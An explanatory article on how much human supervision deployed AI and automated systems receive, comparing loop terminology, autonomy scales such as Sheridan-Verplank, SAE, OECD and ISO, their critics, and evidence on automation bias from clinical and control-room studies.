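# The autonomy spectrum of deployed AI systems, from advisory tools to minimally supervised machines

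## What autonomy means in a deployed AI system

Deployed AI systems differ in how much a person takes part in what they do. Some only advise, like software that marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray for a doctor to diagnose. Some act while a person watches, like a car that steers itself along a motorway while the driver monitors the road. Others work for hours or days with nobody watching. Engineers and lawmakers usually describe these differences as a spectrum of autonomy, with advisory tools at one end and nearly unsupervised machines at the other. A system's place on that spectrum can determine the legal duties of its maker or user, and many people assume that risk rises as supervision falls.

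The word "autonomy" covers systems as different as content recommenders and seafloor mapping vehicles. A content recommender picks which videos or posts a person sees next on an online platform. A seafloor mapping vehicle is a robot submarine that travels back and forth over the seabed and measures it with sonar. Four questions apply to both: who chooses the goal, who chooses the action, who carries it out, and who can stop it in time.

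The company behind a recommender system chooses its goal, typically a measure of how much people watch, click or come back. Software then selects the individual items and displays them without an employee approving each one. A bad recommendation is hard to stop in time, because users can scroll past it only after seeing it and engineers' changes to the software affect only later recommendations.

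Surveyors choose the mapping vehicle's goal, and usually the lines it will follow as well. Its computer works out how to hold course and depth, and its motors carry that out. People on a nearby ship may be able to order it to the surface if their signal gets through, but not when it dives out of range.

Nobody approves the individual actions of either the submarine or the recommender, although most people would call the submarine autonomous and say the recommender only makes suggestions. The surveyors have probably specified the submarine's task in more detail than anyone at the platform has specified what a given user will see.

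### Autonomy, capability and agency

Automation, the broadest term used here, means that a machine does something a person would otherwise do. A dishwasher, for example, automates washing up. A task counts as automated regardless of how much of the wider job the machine does or whether anyone has to stand by.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an AI agent is "designed to operate without user ...". An agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages. The definition extends easily to cars and submarines. A system's autonomy is the extent to which its designers intend it to work without a person's involvement.

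The word "designed" matters because robotics researchers have more often defined autonomy as the ability to run for a long time without an operator. If a car could hold its lane for an hour while the driver slept, that hour would be evidence of autonomy under the ability definition but misuse under the design definition, because the manufacturer built the system for a driver who watches.

Autonomy is distinct from capability, which is how well a system does its task. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a mediocre one can run unattended if its task is simple and well bounded. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose a level of autonomy deliberately while holding capability fixed, though they grant that capability may influence autonomy. Developers seem to have more freedom to lower autonomy than to raise it, because they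 can always make a strong system stop and ask, but removing supervision from a weak system is sensible only on easy tasks.

Agency is distinct from autonomy. Feng and colleagues use the term to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" need mean no more than an impetus for action. In practice, a system's agency depends heavily on its tools. They give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs continuously in the background of an application and does large volumes of sums unsupervised. It has high autonomy but very little power to affect anything. An agent that has many tools but repeatedly stops for its user's feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

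Feng and colleagues let the "user" be another AI system, which matters for software agents. By their wording, an agent that answers to a second agent still has a user involved, even if no person looks at anything. Such cases are no longer unusual. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that its coding agent would by default run in a mode where an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. The number of checks need not fall under this arrangement, but the person's involvement does, so autonomy increases under the person-based definition.

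A system's design limits what it may do unattended, but users decide how much of that autonomy to allow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) therefore uses millions of interactions to measure how much autonomy people actually grant.

### Four kinds of supervision

The most common terms for a person's role in an AI system's operation are "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop." *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, defines them for robotic weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop does both without human input. Outside warfare, the same terms apply to any action a system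 takes. A person in the loop must approve the action, a person on the loop can watch and stop it, and a person out of the loop takes no part while the system acts.

Deployed systems then fall into four kinds.

| Kind | What the system does | What a person does | Place in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Gives a score, ranking, draft or recommendation | Decides, and acts on it | In |
| Supervised | Acts by itself | Watches and must be ready to step in | On |
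| Semi-autonomous | Does part of a task unwatched | Answers a question or takes over at set points | Out between the set points, in at them |
| Minimally supervised | Completes a whole task unwatched | Sets the task beforehand, may get a call for help, checks the results | Out while the system acts |

Other writers draw some of these distinctions differently. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) argues that many systems labeled "human-in-the-loop" are actually "AI-in-the-loop", because the person runs the process and the software assists. That term describes advisory systems well, and it usefully corrects the image of the person as a component in a machine's process.

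Sources disagree more about the unsupervised end. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the term "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, would still place someone who reads the logs once a week on the loop, in an "asynchronous" way, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their term for a system that people review periodically. But someone who reads the logs weekly can change only what the system does next, which doesn't help anyone it has already harmed.

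"Semi-autonomous" varies in meaning more than the other three labels. A British guide for defence project teams, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, applies it to systems that need human input at every stage and so never run unsupervised.

Seven systems will recur as examples:

- A breast-screening reader examines mammograms and flags likely abnormalities for a radiologist.
- A credit score condenses a person's financial record into a number that lenders consult.
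- A content recommender picks what a user of a platform sees next.
- A driver-assistance system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road.
- A driverless taxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, and distant staff can answer its requests for help.
- A mapping vehicle surveys the seabed on a route that people planned beforehand.
- A coding agent writes, runs and changes software, with or without its user's approval of each step.

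### Which decision is the loop about?

Baum and Laux think that being "in the loop" differs from being "on the loop" in the person's causal role, rather than their distance from the machine. A person in the loop must contribute before the process can produce an output. When the process runs by default and the person can prevent or change its output, that person is on the loop. Requiring approval therefore puts someone in the loop, while allowing ten seconds for a veto puts them on the loop, even though the two screens might look almost identical. If the person is away, an action that requires approval doesn't happen, but one that is only subject to a veto goes ahead.

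Under this test, a mandatory sign-off is a gate however little thought goes into it. A supervisor who watches closely and never intervenes changes no output but still plays a part, because they would have corrected a bad one. Baum and Laux add that a person can occupy the right causal position without overseeing well. A clerk who clicks "approve" on everything, for example, is in the loop but oversees nothing. Human Rights Watch had earlier identified the corresponding problem with switches. Its report counts a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision by the human on the loop is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop.

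Terms such as "human in the loop" cause most of their confusion when it is unclear what they apply to, because one system can give a person different kinds of control over different functions. In Baum and Laux's example, an automated car asks for confirmation before changing lanes, so the human is in the loop for lane changes. It reroutes around traffic unless the human objects, so the human is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, and a person can only adjust its sensitivity in advance. The car cannot change the destination without human input, so the human is in the loop for that decision.

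The British defence guide illustrates this with a much older machine, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates an intercept. A human is in the loop for the decision to launch but out of the loop for the guidance to the target. Both descriptions are correct, so a speaker can use the first to reassure an audience or the second to alarm it.

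A video recommender's level of autonomy depends on which decision is being classified. It is an advisory system for deciding what to watch, since nothing plays until the user picks it (autoplay aside). But it is minimally supervised when it decides what appears on the screen, because no person approves or watches the individual choice. People who argue about whether recommenders are "just suggestions" often disagree about which of these two decisions counts.

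The term "human in the loop" also means different things in different professions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace three lineages. In aviation the human is there to prevent unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback that a model can learn from. The user of an AI agent may now be doing all three while also trying to get work done. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) widens the term further to include loops of design, deployment and governance. By that definition almost every system has a human in some loop, so the term no longer helps to distinguish between systems.

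Official terms can also mislead. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its terms with those of a US Defense Department directive on autonomy in weapons and found that the directive's "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons that a human supervises. Policies can avoid this confusion by naming the decisions that involve a human. The 2022 US nuclear policy review does this fairly well, as it includes a commitment to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

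### Supervisory control

Engineers used the term "supervisory control" long before software agents became a concern. It describes an arrangement in which a person sets goals, monitors and occasionally intervenes while a computer runs the machine. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan compares the person to a boss who tells a subordinate about goals, constraints and plans and hears back about accomplishments and difficulties. The machine need not be far away, and one person may supervise several.

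The idea of supervisory control dates back to at least 1967, when the problem was how to operate a robot arm on the Moon, though writers often trace it to 1978 work on undersea robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). An operator on Earth sees the result of each movement only after the signal has made the round trip, and so has to move the arm a little, wait, and move it again. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a remote unit that could make limited decisions of its own under supervision from Earth. Its computer would handle whatever needed a quick response, so the delay would affect only the exchange of instructions and reports. An MIT report from April of that year, McCandlish (1967), uses the term in its title, *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*. As Sheridan notes, the method also helped where there was no delay, because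 a local computer could react to a slipping object faster than a distant operator.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) took up the idea for a different reason in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Human divers were reaching their depth limits. Fixed automation could do the underwater jobs that were always the same, but many were different each time. Sheridan's group at MIT saw the appeal of fully autonomous robots for these one-off jobs, but said that nobody had such robots or understood how to build them. The group thought the reliable course was to add modest computer aid to remotely operated machines and leave the higher-level planning and decisions to the operator. They also expected that as computers took over some human functions, the demands on the remaining ones would grow.

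One example was a system under development in the same laboratory. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut and stored commands to grip, turn half a circle and pull. If the arm then met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on, so the arm let go, went back and turned it again. Otherwise the nut was free. The operator chose the goal and the actions, and the computer determined only whether to repeat them. The operator could interrupt at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

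Today's mapping vehicles run parallel lines over the seabed, which is much closer to the repetitive work that the MIT group thought machines could do than to the one-off jobs it reserved for people. So I don't think these vehicles have proved the group wrong about autonomous undersea robots.

By 1983, supervisory control was common on land and in the air as well. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, found it in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban transit and hospital patient monitoring. For remotely operated robots, *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) places direct control at one extreme and supervisory control at the other, hands-off extreme. On a spectrum that also includes machines nobody is watching, supervisory control is nearer the middle. Researchers have disagreed about how many levels such a spectrum should have, and what each level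 measures, since Sheridan and Verplank's report proposed a ten-level scale.

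## The scales that grade autonomy and what they measure

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea robots. People usually quote the shorter wording from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which runs roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | Who carries out the action |
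|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance; the human must take all decisions and actions | The human |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The human |
| 3 | Narrows the selection down to a few | The human |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The human |
| 5 | Executes that suggestion if the human approves | The computer, with permission |
| 6 | Allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution | The computer, unless the human objects |
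| 7 | Executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | The computer |
| 8 | Informs the human only if asked | The computer |
| 9 | Informs the human only if it decides to | The computer |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human | The computer |

Up to level 4, the computer can only present options, and a person must carry out the action. From level 5, the computer carries out the action itself, though at level 5 it still needs a person's permission.

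The boundary between levels 5 and 6, which separates human approval from human veto, matters at least as much in practice. Baum and Laux use the same boundary to separate "in the loop" from "on the loop".

Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer tells the human afterwards. The scale therefore measures the number of options near the bottom, consent in the middle and reporting near the top. Its numbers only rank the levels. Moving from 5 to 6 removes a person's power to block an action by doing nothing, while moving from 7 to 8 removes a notification, so it would make no sense to treat those steps as equal or to average the levels of two systems.

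The scale also covers only part of a job, because its levels differ mostly in how decisions are made. In the 1978 wording, even level 1 ended with the human turning the job over to the computer to implement, which suits a remotely operated arm. The 2000 paper made this emphasis on decisions explicit in the title of its table. *Automation in Aviation*, a research review by the American non-profit organisation MITRE, gives that title as "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection".

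### Four functions instead of one

The four functions in the 2000 model are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Parasuraman and colleagues grade each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can have a different grade for each. *What to Automate* (2013) uses "type" of automation for the function that a machine supports, and "level" for the division of control between human and machine.

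*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) gives the example of an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. A simple version displays all the nearby aircraft, and a more automated one displays only those most likely to be a threat. Both help the pilot understand the situation, but the simple version leaves the pilot to work out which aircraft are threats. An aid can also help the pilot decide what to do, either by offering a choice, such as climbing or turning left, or by just telling the pilot to climb. Some aids then carry out the manoeuvre.

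The same grading method applies to two systems from the introduction, the breast-screening reader and the mapping vehicle. The grades below are rough, and a particular product's grade could differ.

| Function | Breast-screening reader | Mapping vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Low: a radiographer positions the patient and takes the X-rays | High: the sonar records the seabed for hours unwatched |
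| Analysing it | High: the software examines each image and marks likely abnormalities | Mixed: the vehicle works out its own position, but people process and check the soundings later |
| Choosing an action | Low: a radiologist decides whether the patient needs more tests | Low for the route, which surveyors plan; high for steering corrections along it |
| Carrying it out | None: clinic staff call the patient back | High: the vehicle runs the whole route |

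The screening software does more of the interpretation than the underwater vehicle does, but a single grade for autonomy would not show this. Most people would probably grade the vehicle higher because it spends hours alone underwater. A radiologist who trusts the software too much may miss a tumour, and that danger comes from interpretation, the one function in which the software has a high grade.

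On the ten-level scale, the vehicle gets different defensible grades for different decisions, and none of them describes the vehicle as a whole. The screening software suggests where to look, which puts it at about level 3 or 4. The surveyors draw the vehicle's route themselves, so for that decision the vehicle is near level 1, lower than the software, even though the software never touches a patient. For steering corrections, the vehicle is at level 7 or 8.

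### The six driving levels

SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards, defines six levels of driving automation in document J3016. In the April 2021 edition, the levels differ in who steers and controls speed, who watches the road, and who provides the fallback. The fallback is the response when a system fails or leaves its operating domain, which is the set of conditions, such as place, weather and speed, that its makers designed it for.

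| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who provides the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial | System does both | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who must take over when the system requests it |
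| 4, high | System | System | System |
| 5, full | System | System | System, with no restricted operating domain |

The person's role changes most between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car can steer, brake and accelerate for an hour without help, but the driver must watch for anything it misses. At level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must stay ready to drive. At level 4 nobody needs to be ready, because the system has to reach a safe state by itself, for instance by pulling over. Level 5 adds only the ability to drive wherever and whenever a human driver reasonably could.

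The driver-assistance system among the seven examples is at level 2. The driverless taxi is at level 4, even though remote staff answer its requests for help, because it does its own driving and provides its own fallback.

SAE assigns levels to features rather than cars, so one car can have a level 2 feature for motorways and a level 4 feature that parks it in a particular garage. The level depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, so a test drive can't change it. Autonomy also depends on design in the definition from Feng and colleagues. SAE says a higher number doesn't mean a better or more sophisticated system, and it advises against calling a system "autonomous" at any level.

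Few drivers read J3016, however. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* criticises the six levels for oversimplifying the technology and confusing buyers, and proposes telling them only whether they are "driving" or "riding". It also lists what a person must do well once the car handles the routine work: know where each feature works, judge whether to let it continue, fight off boredom and keep their own driving skills in practice. The two terms would help at level 2, where the person is plainly still driving. Level 3 is harder to fit, because the person may look away like a passenger but must take over on request.

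### The OECD and ISO categories

SAE could write precise questions because its scale covers only driving. Scales for AI in general have to cover tasks as different as scoring a loan application and steering a robot, so they are less specific about each.

The *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (OECD, 2022), from an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, grades "action autonomy" at four levels. A system with no action autonomy cannot act on its own output, which a person can use or disregard at will. A low-autonomy system acts if a human agrees, a medium-autonomy system acts unless a human vetoes, and a high-autonomy system acts without human involvement. The OECD also calls the last three levels human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop.

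These categories condense the 1978 scale. The first covers levels 1 to 4, low autonomy is level 5, medium is level 6, and high covers the levels above that. They keep the two most important boundaries and drop the distinctions about reporting. But they have no obvious place for a semi-autonomous system, such as a coding agent that works alone for an hour and then stops to ask a question. The agent switches from high to low autonomy when it stops, and the user's experience depends on how often this happens.

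The OECD framework mixes two meanings of "supervised". It describes self-driving vehicles as autonomous because they need no human supervision to act, but says their object recognition is not autonomous because it relies on supervised learning. Supervised learning trains software on examples labeled with the correct answers. It doesn't involve anyone watching the vehicle on the road, so it has no bearing on how much a person takes part in the drive.

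ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology from 2022, has seven categories. The first six describe automation:

- With no automation, an operator fully controls the system.
- With assistance, the system helps an operator.
- Under partial automation, some sub-functions run automatically while someone outside the system stays in control.
- Under conditional automation, the system performs a specific task in a sustained way while someone stands ready to take over.
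- Under high automation, it performs parts of its mission without outside intervention.
- Under full automation, it performs the entire mission that way.

The standard reserves its seventh category, autonomy, for a system that can change its own goals or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A mapping vehicle that surveys unwatched for two days would have full automation but no autonomy, because it can't decide to map somewhere else. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, which considers only how much a person takes part, the same vehicle is highly autonomous.

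The ISO names are also similar enough to SAE's to cause confusion. SAE's "high" automation covers a taxi that completes a whole journey and handles its own failures within its operating domain, while ISO's "high" covers a system that completes only parts of its mission on its own. The driverless taxi is therefore "high" under SAE and arguably "full" under ISO.

| Scale | Division of work | Duty to watch | Responsibility for failure |
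|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels | Yes, for choosing and starting an action | No, though level 6 is pointless unless someone watches | No |
| Four functions | Yes, separately for each function | No | No |
| SAE levels | Yes, for driving | Yes | Yes, as the duty to provide the fallback |
| OECD categories | Only for acting on an output | No, though a veto implies it | No |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Yes, for the mission as a whole | Only a duty to be ready, under conditional automation | Only a readiness to take over, under conditional automation |

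Only the SAE levels cover all three columns. Even in these levels, responsibility for failure means who has to act when something goes wrong, not who pays for the damage. SAE presents its levels as technical definitions, although lawmakers have since attached duties to them. Feng and colleagues instead name five roles that a user of a software agent can play, from operator to observer.

### The case against levels

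Critics object to levels of autonomy for different and sometimes conflicting reasons. Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that a single scale makes designers think they have to choose between human control and automation, and he proposes putting the two on separate axes. A bicycle gives its rider a lot of control with little automation. An airbag is highly automated and gives people little control, because nobody could intervene in time. A mousetrap has little of either. He thinks designers should often aim for a lot of both, and gives the example of a surgical robot that lets surgeons make more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach.

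Whether this refutes the ladder depends on what "control" means. For a single decision, the trade-off holds by definition, because the robot either needs the surgeon's approval before it cuts or doesn't. But a surgeon can gain control over the result by handing over part of the execution. If she directs every cut while the robot steadies the blade, she has more control over where the incision goes. The four-function model easily describes this as high automation in carrying out the action and low automation in choosing it.

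Shneiderman knows the model and thinks it still implies that full automation is the goal. That seems unfair. Parasuraman and colleagues make the effect on human performance their main test of how far to automate each function, so a designer could follow their method and end up automating less. His criticism applies better to people who treat the top of the scale as the goal.

He also accuses SAE of adopting an "unnecessary trade-off". He prints a summary of level 2 that describes the driver's hands as off the wheel and foot as off the pedal, but omits the driver's duty to watch the road. If a specialist in human-computer interaction can leave out level 2's most important condition, a car buyer might easily misunderstand the level.

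Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object in *Coactive Design* (2014) that a level of autonomy records only how work is divided between people and machines. They start instead from interdependence, the ways in which people and machines rely on each other to get a job done, which continues after the work is divided. A person who hands a task to a machine still needs to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next and be able to redirect it.

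Suppose two coding agents both wait for approval before they change a program. One shows its user a short, readable account of each change, and the other shows several thousand lines of raw code. Both are at level 5, but only the first gives the user a realistic chance of catching a mistake.

Shneiderman rejects this school's language because he thinks computers are not teammates or "co-active partners" and should simply support human activity. Yet one of his own cases, the Boeing 737 MAX, supports the school's argument. Boeing fitted the airliner with flight-control software called MCAS but did not describe it in the user manual or train pilots to switch to manual override. Levels 8 and 9 of the old scale cover software that acts without telling anyone, but they can't show whether the crew knows the software exists.

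The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, objected in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that a system's level changes during use. It noted that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that people and computers may share each one differently from moment to moment. A system can therefore be at more than one level at once. An uncrewed aircraft might follow its waypoints automatically while an operator directs its camera, then turn for home by itself if it loses contact.

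When the mapping vehicle dives out of range, the people on the ship go from on the loop to out of the loop, so the vehicle's level of autonomy changes even though its software stays the same.

The Defense Science Board wanted the Defense Department to stop using levels of autonomy. Its task force had seen the military services spend time and money on competing definitions, and it thought that using levels as a roadmap had led engineers to add functions to the machine when they should have been designing how people and machines would work together. The resulting systems were brittle, and the services needed extra staff to make up for what the systems couldn't do.

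The board proposed replacing levels with three ways of looking at a design. Designers would ask which people it serves, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. They would track the allocation of work across the start, middle and end of a mission. They would also state the trade-offs openly, such as whether a system that finds the best plan for expected conditions will cope badly with a surprise.

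According to the board, Sheridan's levels began as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given point in a mission. Others turned them into stages of development. Sheridan seems to have been uneasy about this, since Shneiderman quotes him remarking in 2000 that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". *What to Automate* traces many of the problems of automation to designers who fix its type and level in advance. That is a reason to let the division of work vary, but engineers who do so still need a way to describe it.

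### The defence of levels

Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who developed the 2000 model with two colleagues, defended it in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He was replying to David Kaber, an engineer who had questioned how useful such frameworks are for design. Wickens relies on a measure he calls the degree of automation, which is higher if a system automates a later function, such as deciding instead of analysing, or does more of the work within one function. He argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can answer some of Kaber's concerns.

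Wickens uses the degree of automation to predict how well people will perform. As it rises, they should do better with less effort while the automation works, and worse when it fails. He and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

Wickens describes a test on a simulator of a NASA robotic arm, which is hard to steer because the operator has to combine three camera views. Some participants steered by hand, some steered with an orange line marking the correct path, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After several hours of practice with automation that never failed, they completed six normal trials. On the seventh, the coordinates were wrong, so the guidance led the arm towards a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed.

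The autopilot produced the best results on the normal trials and the worst on the seventh. The orange line helped on the normal trials and did very little harm when it was wrong. So the results depended on which function the designers had automated, as the model predicts, and the better design for an unreliable system left the steering to the person.

The broader evidence comes from a 2014 analysis that pooled 18 studies. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, report that, as predicted, higher degrees of automation went with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and less awareness of what was going on. They admit that few of the studies involved real operators in complex workplaces. Wickens adds that the link with awareness was statistically significant but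 weak, and that it doesn't prove that lost awareness causes the poor response to failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the pattern carries over to such workplaces. They agree with Kaber that a model of how one person processes information may not describe operators in complex systems, where teamwork and trust also affect the outcome. In 2019 they published a study of professional crews who worked in a simulated nuclear power plant with a computer aid at different degrees of automation. The crews handled failures no worse at higher degrees, and their awareness improved on the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

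Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested a failure of the plant rather than of the automation. A valve failed while the computer aid kept working, and a better aid should help people deal with a broken valve. The study also had only eight crews in each condition and didn't measure routine performance. These are good objections, and the one about the valve is close to decisive, because the model's prediction concerns failures of the automation itself. But they only remove a piece of evidence against the model without supplying the missing evidence from real workplaces, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open.

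Wickens himself reports a second experiment that complicates the defence. In it, 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The aid worked perfectly for several blocks of trials, then recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. This first failure did much less damage among the half of the participants who had an extra display showing the aircraft's heights. Both groups had the same degree of automation but differed in how much they could see, which is the kind of thing Johnson and Bradshaw say the levels leave out.

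The evidence supports a narrower use of levels than most people make of them. Wickens's research gives a reason to record which function a machine has taken over and how much of it, at least where someone will have to cope when the machine fails. It doesn't support giving a whole machine a single number or the idea that engineers should work their way up the scale, and the critics are right to reject both.

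The SAE levels are better than Shneiderman's criticism suggests, because each level applies to a particular feature, usually within a stated operating domain, and specifies who or what is responsible for monitoring and fallback. But the levels don't measure how well the feature handles a wet road at night, or whether a person who has stopped paying attention can take over in time.

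## Advisory tools, and when advice becomes the decision

Advisory systems leave the decision to a person, but the form of the advice affects how much they have left to decide. A score leaves the person to work out what to do about it, as when a lender sees an applicant's credit score. A ranked list lets the person choose any option, but they are unlikely to consider the ones at the bottom. A draft, such as a letter or a change to a program, is a finished piece of work that the person can use, edit or throw away. Throwing it away means doing the work again, so people have a reason to accept a mediocre draft.

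A default takes effect unless someone changes it, whereas a score, a list or a draft has no effect if the person ignores it. A default therefore belongs at about level 6 of the ten-level scale, where the human can only veto, and strictly speaking the person has moved from in the loop to on the loop. On video platforms, autoplay turns the recommender's suggestion into a default, so the next video starts unless the viewer stops it.

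### What keeps advice advisory

A person with the final say may still contribute nothing to the decision. Advice stays advisory only if that person has information that didn't come from the tool, enough time to use it, the competence to judge the case, the authority to disagree, and no penalty for disagreeing.

A radiologist who uses screening software can check its advice against the mammogram, but a loan officer who sees only a name and a credit score has only a hunch as a basis for disagreeing with the score. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court treated a German credit score as a decision in itself when lenders rely on it heavily.

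The time a person needs to review advice depends on how hard it is to check. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a 2023 report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues on a Swedish breast-screening trial, assumes that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, or one every 72 seconds. That may be plenty for a specialist looking at a few images, but a programmer couldn't check several thousand lines from a coding agent in 72 seconds. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, people become more likely to defer to software as its output gets harder to verify.

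People can lose skill while they use an advisory tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial of software that marked suspicious growths during colonoscopies. With the software, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. In another study, the rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use. The second study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the fall. But if the software did cause it, it weakened the skill doctors need to notice its mistakes.

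Judges in the United States can overrule the risk scores that software gives defendants, which keeps the decision with the judge but doesn't make it better than the software's recommendation. A 2023 policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW cites a Human Rights Watch finding that judges commonly overrule the scores in ways that harm defendants. It also cites a later study that found judges would have jailed considerably fewer people, without reducing public safety, if they had followed the recommendations.

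Penalties for disagreeing are harder to observe, though the Swedish trial gives some indication. The researchers told radiologists to call back women whose scans the software placed in the top 1% for risk, except for obvious false alarms. Of the 490 women with such scans, the radiologists called back 189 and didn't call back the other 301. Of those called back, 136 had cancer. Radiologists who expected trouble for contradicting the software would probably have followed it more often.

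### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without adequate checking. It leads to two kinds of error. A radiologist may act on wrong advice, for example by calling back a healthy woman because the software flagged her scan. A radiologist may also pass a scan as clear because the software failed to mark a tumour that the radiologist would have spotted unaided.

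*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested the effect of wrong advice on 27 radiologists, who graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. Experience therefore reduced the effect of wrong advice but did not eliminate it.

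Sánchez also reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. He considers the evidence of harm preliminary because it comes from single studies or from study designs that don't rule out other explanations.

Large language models can give doctors more open-ended advice because they can discuss a whole case in ordinary prose. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. The physicians with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians made little use of the excellent advice available to them, which is the opposite of automation bias.

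*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomised trial of what happens when such advice is wrong. The resulting preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compares physicians who received some erroneous recommendations with others who received only error-free ones. All had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. According to Sánchez, wrong advice still misled them. The comparison shows that errors in the advice do harm, but the trial would need a group without AI to show whether having it left the physicians worse off.

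*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that compared AI advice with an unaided baseline. Correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision by a factor of ten, while incorrect recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. Willingness to follow advice can therefore improve or worsen decisions, depending on whether the tool is right.

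The timing of advice may matter too, because doctors who have already formed a view can compare the advice with it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 randomised simulation, tested a voice-based system that made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information from the patient. The paper reports a sign of overreliance in this setting too.

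Experiments of this kind have to include plenty of wrong advice to produce enough errors to study. In the Dratsch experiment, 30% of the suggestions given after the first ten scans were wrong. The results show how vulnerable people are to a tool's mistakes, but the net effect in a clinic also depends on how often the tool makes them. To measure that effect, researchers have to try the tool on ordinary patients.

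### The Swedish screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, compared two ways of reading screening mammograms among nearly 106,000 women in south-west Sweden. In the first, two radiologists read each mammogram, as European guidelines recommend, but this is hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce. In the second, software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

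The software also marked suspicious areas on scans with risk scores of 8 or more. Radiologists read each scan first without the marks and then with them, so they could form their own view of the image, but they could see the risk score from the start.

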